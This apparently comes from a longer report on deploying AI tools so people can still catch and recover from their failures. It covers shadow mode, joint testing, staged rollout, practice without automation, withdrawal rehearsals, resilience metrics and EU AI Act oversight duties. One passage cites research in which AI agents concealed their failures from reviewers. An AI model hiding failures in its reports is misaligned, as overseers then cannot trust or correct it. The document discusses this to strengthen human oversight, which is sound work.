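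Woods also links a tool's capability with its authority, which is what people allow it to do. An organisation can keep the two separate. Penda, for example, could replace GPT-4o with a much better model and still let it only display alerts. A more capable tool might also do less damage per mistake if it were better at detecting that something had gone wrong and stopping. Woods's warning is strongest where an organisation responds to each improvement by removing another limit, as his law of stretched systems would lead him to expect.

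Withholding authority from the AI also has a drawback. If AI Consult had been able to change prescriptions by itself, it would have acted on the 918 pieces of advice that the experts approved of, many of which officers ignored or followed only in part. It would also have acted on the 42 that the experts considered unsafe or inappropriate, and no officer could have refused. The experts' ratings do not show whether patients would have been better off, because they do not measure how much good the typical alert would have done or how much harm the worst ones would have done.

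### What would settle the dispute

Much of this disagreement is about quantities that researchers could measure. To measure overall safety, they would need trials that count harm to patients or customers instead of errors in records, and enough participants to detect rare events. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions. Trials could also report separately on the cases where the AI was wrong, and include a later period without the tool to show whether people had gained or lost skill.

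To measure the automation's reliability, airlines would have to record ordinary flights as carefully as accidents, including malfunctions that crews handled so well that nobody investigated them. Replaying those malfunctions in a simulator without a crew would then show how many the automation could have handled alone. If it handled nearly all of them, including faults its designers had not seen, the case for keeping pilots as a safeguard would be much weaker.

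A company could use Penda's shadow mode to safely test an AI agent that responds to outages. For a year, the agent would follow every real outage and record each action it would take, without acting. Engineers could then compare its choices with what actually restored the service, and try its riskier proposals on a copy of the system. The objection would gain a lot of support if the agent had found the right remedy in most of the unusual outages and proposed nothing that would have made them worse. Engineers could also use the records to test Woods's warning by working out how much damage each wrong action would have done at different levels of authority.

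Even with measurements, people would still disagree about how much risk is worth accepting. The MASAI researchers had to decide in advance how much worse than two radiologists the AI could be and still be acceptable. Their 20% margin would have allowed about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women. Because radiologists are scarce, the time saved could help patients, but not necessarily the women with those extra cancers.

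## Introducing AI so that people can still cope with failure

An organisation that wants an AI tool this year can't wait for a trial with 100,000 patients, but it can introduce the tool so that people can still notice its failures and recover from them. Researchers and regulators have proposed many measures for this. Most respond to a known way that things go wrong, but few have support from a trial in a real workplace.

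### Before launch

Managers' descriptions of the work leave out many of the checks that keep it safe, so a plan based on those descriptions can remove a check by accident, as happened with the red code for urgent orders at the Veterans Affairs hospitals. To find these checks in advance, somebody has to sit with the staff on several shifts, including a bad one, and ask what they would miss if a given form, screen or conversation disappeared.

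Patterson and colleagues found several side effects of the bar codes in only about 80 hours of observation. But they found most of them after the software was in use, and there seems to be no comparison between hospitals that studied the work before introducing the software and hospitals that did not. Another limitation of studying the work beforehand is that it describes how people work without the tool, and the tool will change how they work.

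The organisation therefore also needs to test people and the tool together on cases where the tool is wrong, as in joint activity testing. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes a simple way to score such a test. Each person answers a case alone, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. For the cases with wrong advice, the testers compare how often people were right before and after they saw it. Liu applied this to data from earlier experiments:

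| Task | Participants | Right before wrong advice | Right after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging art | 244 | 51% | 34% |
| Dermatology | 223 | 51% | 44% |
| Planning trips | 258 | 47% | 46% |

The first answer matters because some cases are hard with or without the tool. In the trip-planning experiment, the share of correct final answers ranged from 21% to 72% across six versions of the task. The share of correct first answers had varied in much the same way, and the advice had little effect. Someone who saw only the final answers might wrongly conclude that bad advice did far more damage in some versions than in others.

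Testers also need cases where the tool is right. In the art experiment, the people who did best when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. Wrong advice would not hurt the performance of a nurse who ignored the tool completely, so testing her only on those cases would not show that she gets no benefit from it.

A test like this can include only the kinds of mistake the testers thought of, and the organisation would have to repeat it after every major update.

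### Making the tool visible and easy to redirect

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) describes what a machine would have to do to take part in a team the way people do. People who work together well agree, often without saying so, to pursue shared goals and to warn each other if they can't continue. They can predict and redirect each other's actions, and they repair misunderstandings.

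Several of the challenges concern late or confusing handovers. When ice builds up on an aircraft's wings and makes the lift uneven, the autopilot can correct for it without alerting the crew. They may notice nothing until the autopilot is close to its limit, so they take over late and the aircraft may lurch. Klein and colleagues want automation to signal that it is having trouble or taking extreme action while people still have time to prepare. The usual solution is an alarm with a fixed threshold, but these alarms tend to go off too early and too often, or too late.

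An agent that repairs outages could similarly report that it has restarted the same server three times and has one remedy left to try. The engineer should also be able to redirect it. Klein and colleagues recommend rules that people can change while an agent is running, without rewriting its code. With such rules, the engineer could forbid further restarts but let the agent keep collecting evidence.

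Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, say that designers have to build in ways for people to see what a system is doing and to correct it from the beginning. A hospital that buys a finished product can't easily add these. Before it signs the contract, it should check whether a nurse can see how old the data behind a risk score are, whether she can correct the score, and whether the correction will reach the next shift.

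*Ten Challenges* is an essay and doesn't test whether people recover better with a machine designed this way. More information can also make things worse because people have to read it. Klein and colleagues recognise this in their tenth challenge, which is to limit the time and effort that coordination takes. An AI agent's account of what it did may also be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed their failures, and they suggest comparing an agent's summaries with the raw record of its actions. The engineer's screen should therefore show the server's own records alongside the agent's report.

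Another design makes people think before they accept AI advice, such as by asking for their own answer first. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues with 199 people, in which such designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. However, participants liked them less, and staff may find ways around a step they dislike. An organisation would do better to reserve this step for decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences.

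### Staging the rollout and reserving time

A staged rollout limits how many people encounter the same fault at once and lets the organisation improve the tool before everyone depends on it. Penda, for instance, improved its alerts while only half of its officers had them.

Each stage can give the AI more authority as well as more users. An agent might begin in shadow mode, then make proposals, and later act by itself where a mistake is easy to undo. The organisation should decide in advance which results would make it go back a stage. That decision is much harder once it has promised the savings to its investors or let experienced staff leave.

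Early results can be too favourable because the first users are often enthusiasts who get more help than later users will. A small trial also can't reveal problems that come from scale, such as Waymo's backlog of confirmation requests. Before each expansion, the organisation should work out what would happen if every user or machine needed help in the same hour.

Reserving time for checking is meant to prevent saturation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 answers to test questions, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops were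 about people's experience and needs, so they are weak evidence about which approach catches the most errors.

An employer can do the same division before launch. If a careful check takes one minute and staff have only 20 minutes for 82 answers, they could carefully check 20 chosen at random. This would give a better estimate of how often the AI is wrong than glancing at all 82, but staff would miss any mistakes in the other 62. That may be acceptable for practice exercises but not for final exams.

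A manager under pressure can easily fill reserved time with other work. A limit on the tool's output is harder to ignore. For example, the employer could let the tool produce only as many drafts a day as staff have time to check, though the employer would then lose some of the speed it paid for. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend removing output targets that discourage careful checking, and choosing overseers who don't benefit when the AI's work is approved.

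Adding another approver does not create more time for review either. A rule requiring senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes, which Amazon denied introducing, would make those changes wait for the people with the least time to review them.

### Practising without the tool: manual flying

Airlines have been dealing with pilots' loss of practice at manual flying for decades. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is still current, advises them on how to keep pilots able to fly by hand. On average, pilots fly by hand for only a small part of their flying time, usually at take-off and landing. The FAA's analyses of accidents and incidents identified fading manual skill as a potential weakness.

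The FAA recommends that airlines encourage manual flying on ordinary flights as well as in simulators. Pilots should at least occasionally fly the whole departure and arrival by hand, and potentially the entire flight. The captain decides when this is sensible, based on the weather, traffic, time of day, crew's experience and state of the aircraft. The FAA advises against blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them.

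Pilots should also practise with only some of the automation switched off. They might fly with the autothrottle on and the autopilot off, or the other way round. This prepares them well for real failures, because automation often fails in part, as it did on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951.

Manual flying requires judgment as well as physical skill. The FAA found that pilots' errors in abnormal events often involved cognitive skills, such as assessing a situation and deciding what to do. It also warns that pilots know many standard exercises so well that passing them may not show how skilled they are. Training should therefore include surprises, such as an approach by eye from 20 miles out without automatic thrust, steering cues on the display or guidance from controllers.

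The FAA based its advice on extensive studies of accidents and incidents, but it reports no trial in which airlines that followed the advice did better than others. Its caution about quotas also suggests that nobody knows how much practice is enough. The guidance isn't binding, and airlines that follow it could still miss the pilots who most need practice. If captains choose when to fly by hand, confident ones may do it often while rusty ones leave the autopilot on. The FAA also recommends evaluating pilots' manual flying regularly, which should help airlines identify those who need more practice.

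The same approach could work in other jobs where people can choose a quiet moment and switch the tool back on if they get into trouble. If a coding tool makes developers 50% faster, and each developer works without it for half a day in every ten working days, the team would lose only about 1.7% of its output. This assumes that half a day is enough, which no study has established.

How the developers spend that half day also matters. By the FAA's reasoning, a colleague could plant an unfamiliar fault in a copy of the system and ask them to find it. A hospital has a harder choice, because withholding a useful tool could harm a patient. The hospital could instead have radiologists read old scans without AI, since those patients' diagnoses are already known.

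### Rehearsing the tool's withdrawal

A clinic's doctors may still be able to write good notes by hand but no longer have enough time between appointments to do so. Having each doctor practise writing notes would not reveal this lack of time. To find out whether the clinic can work without its AI scribe, the manager could switch the scribe off on an ordinary, fully booked day, and switch it back on if the waiting time passed an agreed limit.

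Liu and colleagues recommend rehearsing for both a tool that is unavailable and one that produces poor output. The second rehearsal is harder to arrange but may teach staff more, because they may take weeks to notice that an AI scribe has started leaving out allergies, whereas they notice immediately when it stops working. The clinic could rehearse this safely with recordings of invented consultations and notes that contain deliberate omissions.

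A rehearsal shows little if managers announce it well ahead, choose a quiet day and bring in extra staff. It can also succeed because one specialist handles every difficult case. The team may then look well coordinated but struggle when she is away, so it should repeat the rehearsal without her.

One training day is unlikely to be enough. Liu and colleagues cite a review of 37 studies of general resilience training at work, which found a small benefit soon after training (0.26 standard deviations) that had shrunk to 0.07 at later follow-ups. Those programmes did not teach people to work without a particular tool. Rehearsing that might have more lasting effects, but nobody has measured this.

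### After an incident

Reviewers usually ask what went wrong, but they should also ask what had been preventing the same failure until then. Suppose an AI tool drafts discharge letters, and one patient goes home with the wrong dose. The reviewers discover that the tool has made this mistake about once a week for a year. A pharmacist had been correcting it whenever she read through the letters, although this was not part of her job. This time the mistake reached the patient because she was on holiday.

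If the report records only that a doctor failed to check the letter, the hospital will probably send doctors a reminder. If it also describes what the pharmacist did, the hospital can repair the tool or officially assign someone to do the check and give them time for it. Managers will also know what the hospital might lose by moving her to another ward. Before each update or staffing change, they could review a list of such adaptations to see which ones the change would remove.

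There is little direct evidence that keeping such a list reduces failures. The Veterans Affairs software is an encouraging case, because its designers planned to allow something close to the nurse's workaround for the patient with chest pain. But the list would depend on staff reporting their adaptations without fear of punishment, and managers would have to revise it whenever an update changed the tool's mistakes.

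### What to measure

Most organisations already count a tool's output and errors. Liu and colleagues suggest also measuring how well people cope, though each measure can be misleading in its own way.

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach expert help | Whether somebody who understands the work is still available | It looks good even if one person answers every call |
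| Time to detect a failure | Whether people notice problems early | It leaves out failures that nobody has found |
| Time to recover | Whether people have enough skill and spare capacity | It depends on how hard the failures were |
| Override rate | How often people reject the tool's output | A low rate can mean a good tool or inattentive staff |
| Near-miss rate | Which problems people catch before they do harm | It rises when staff become more willing to report |
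| Unassisted performance | Whether people can still do the work alone | People may prepare for the test |

An AI tool can raise the average recovery time even if people fix failures as quickly as before. Suppose a company has 90 easy failures a year, which take 10 minutes each to fix, and 10 hard ones, which take two hours each. The average is 21 minutes. If an AI tool then prevents 80 of the easy failures, the average rises to 65 minutes, although the company spends less time on failures overall. Managers should therefore compare recovery times separately for easy and hard failures.

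Planted errors can help explain a low override rate. Mitchell and colleagues suggest putting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. They also suggest checking whether review time falls while approvals stay constant, or fails to rise when the work becomes more complex. They warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge employees. Reviewers might also learn to hunt for planted errors instead of real ones. Whoever plants the errors must be able to remove any the reviewer misses before they reach a customer.

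Some of these measures have been tested on people much more than others. In 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed a trial that would randomly assign a procedure for getting help, introduce AI errors and record whether people noticed them, whether help arrived and how long recovery took. Another part of the trial would take the AI away. They did not report carrying it out.

Liu's 2026 paper does use data on 1,074 people from five earlier experiments. In one, people chose chess moves with an AI's help. For one group, the quality of the AI's advice fell from 80% to 20% after the first 20 of 30 trials. People in this group chose a good move in 69.6% of the ten trials before the change, 20.8% of the next five and 32.8% of the last five. They kept 30% and then 47% of their earlier performance, and Liu's score is the average of the two, 38.5%. Of the 48 people whose earlier performance was high enough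 for an individual score, only about four got back to 90% of that performance.

The moves people chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop in quality, so the change in the AI explains the fall. But the score combines the effect of being misled with the effect of losing good advice, because the starting level included help from a good AI. A player who ignored the AI after the change and returned to her normal unaided level could still appear to have coped badly. An employer who used this score should also measure how well people do without AI.

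In another of the experiments, a tutorial helped people with a poor sense of their own performance judge it more accurately, but how well participants did when the AI was wrong did not clearly change. An employer who evaluated such training by asking staff to rate themselves could therefore overestimate how well it had worked.

Liu looked at the data while developing the measures and recruited no new participants, so the results are not an independent test of the measures. The experiments concerned individual decisions, so they can't show whether measuring the time to reach an expert, or the time a hospital takes to recover, would identify workplaces that cope badly.

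### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act makes some of these recommendations legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. According to National Law Review, high-risk systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, as well as in some regulated products, such as medical devices. An ordinary coding assistant would usually not be classed as high-risk.

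Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard, override or reverse it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

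Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force a few days earlier postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

For machinery, by contrast, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the Commission to write the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight, into the separate law on machinery. It does not list Article 26, which covers the duties of organisations that use AI, for transfer. The maker of an AI-controlled machine may therefore have to design it for human oversight without the factory having the AI Act's duty to appoint a competent overseer.

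The duty to assign an overseer does more to ensure that the person has authority than that they have enough time or skill. A deployer would clearly break Article 26 if it appointed someone with no power to reject the system's output. But the overloaded reviewer who had three hours for 40 code changes had too little time, and if the Act covered her, her employer could still claim to have met the duty as long as she was qualified and free to reject any change.

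"Necessary support" might include enough time, but the article does not define the term. The full text in activeMind.legal's *Article 26* also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when carrying out the oversight measures. Skill is somewhat better protected, because overseers must have the necessary competence, and a regulator could argue that someone whose skill has faded no longer has it. However, Article 26 does not specifically require the practice that would keep overseers competent.

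Faas and colleagues describe four conditions for effective oversight, drawn from Sterz and others. An overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over her own conduct, which fatigue can weaken, and the motivation to do the job well. Article 26 mentions authority, competence and training, which cover power and knowledge fairly directly. Its term "support" covers fatigue and motivation only if it includes reasonable hours, breaks and targets that don't reward quick approval.

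A law that applies to both exam marking and medical scans could hardly set a number of minutes per case. The general wording also helps overloaded overseers, who can cite it when they ask for more time. Regulators could make it more demanding by asking deployers for evidence of how long a careful check takes, how long overseers actually get, how many planted errors they catch and when they last did the work without AI. If fully qualified overseers still missed most of the planted errors, the deployer would have to change their working conditions or stop relying on them as a safeguard.
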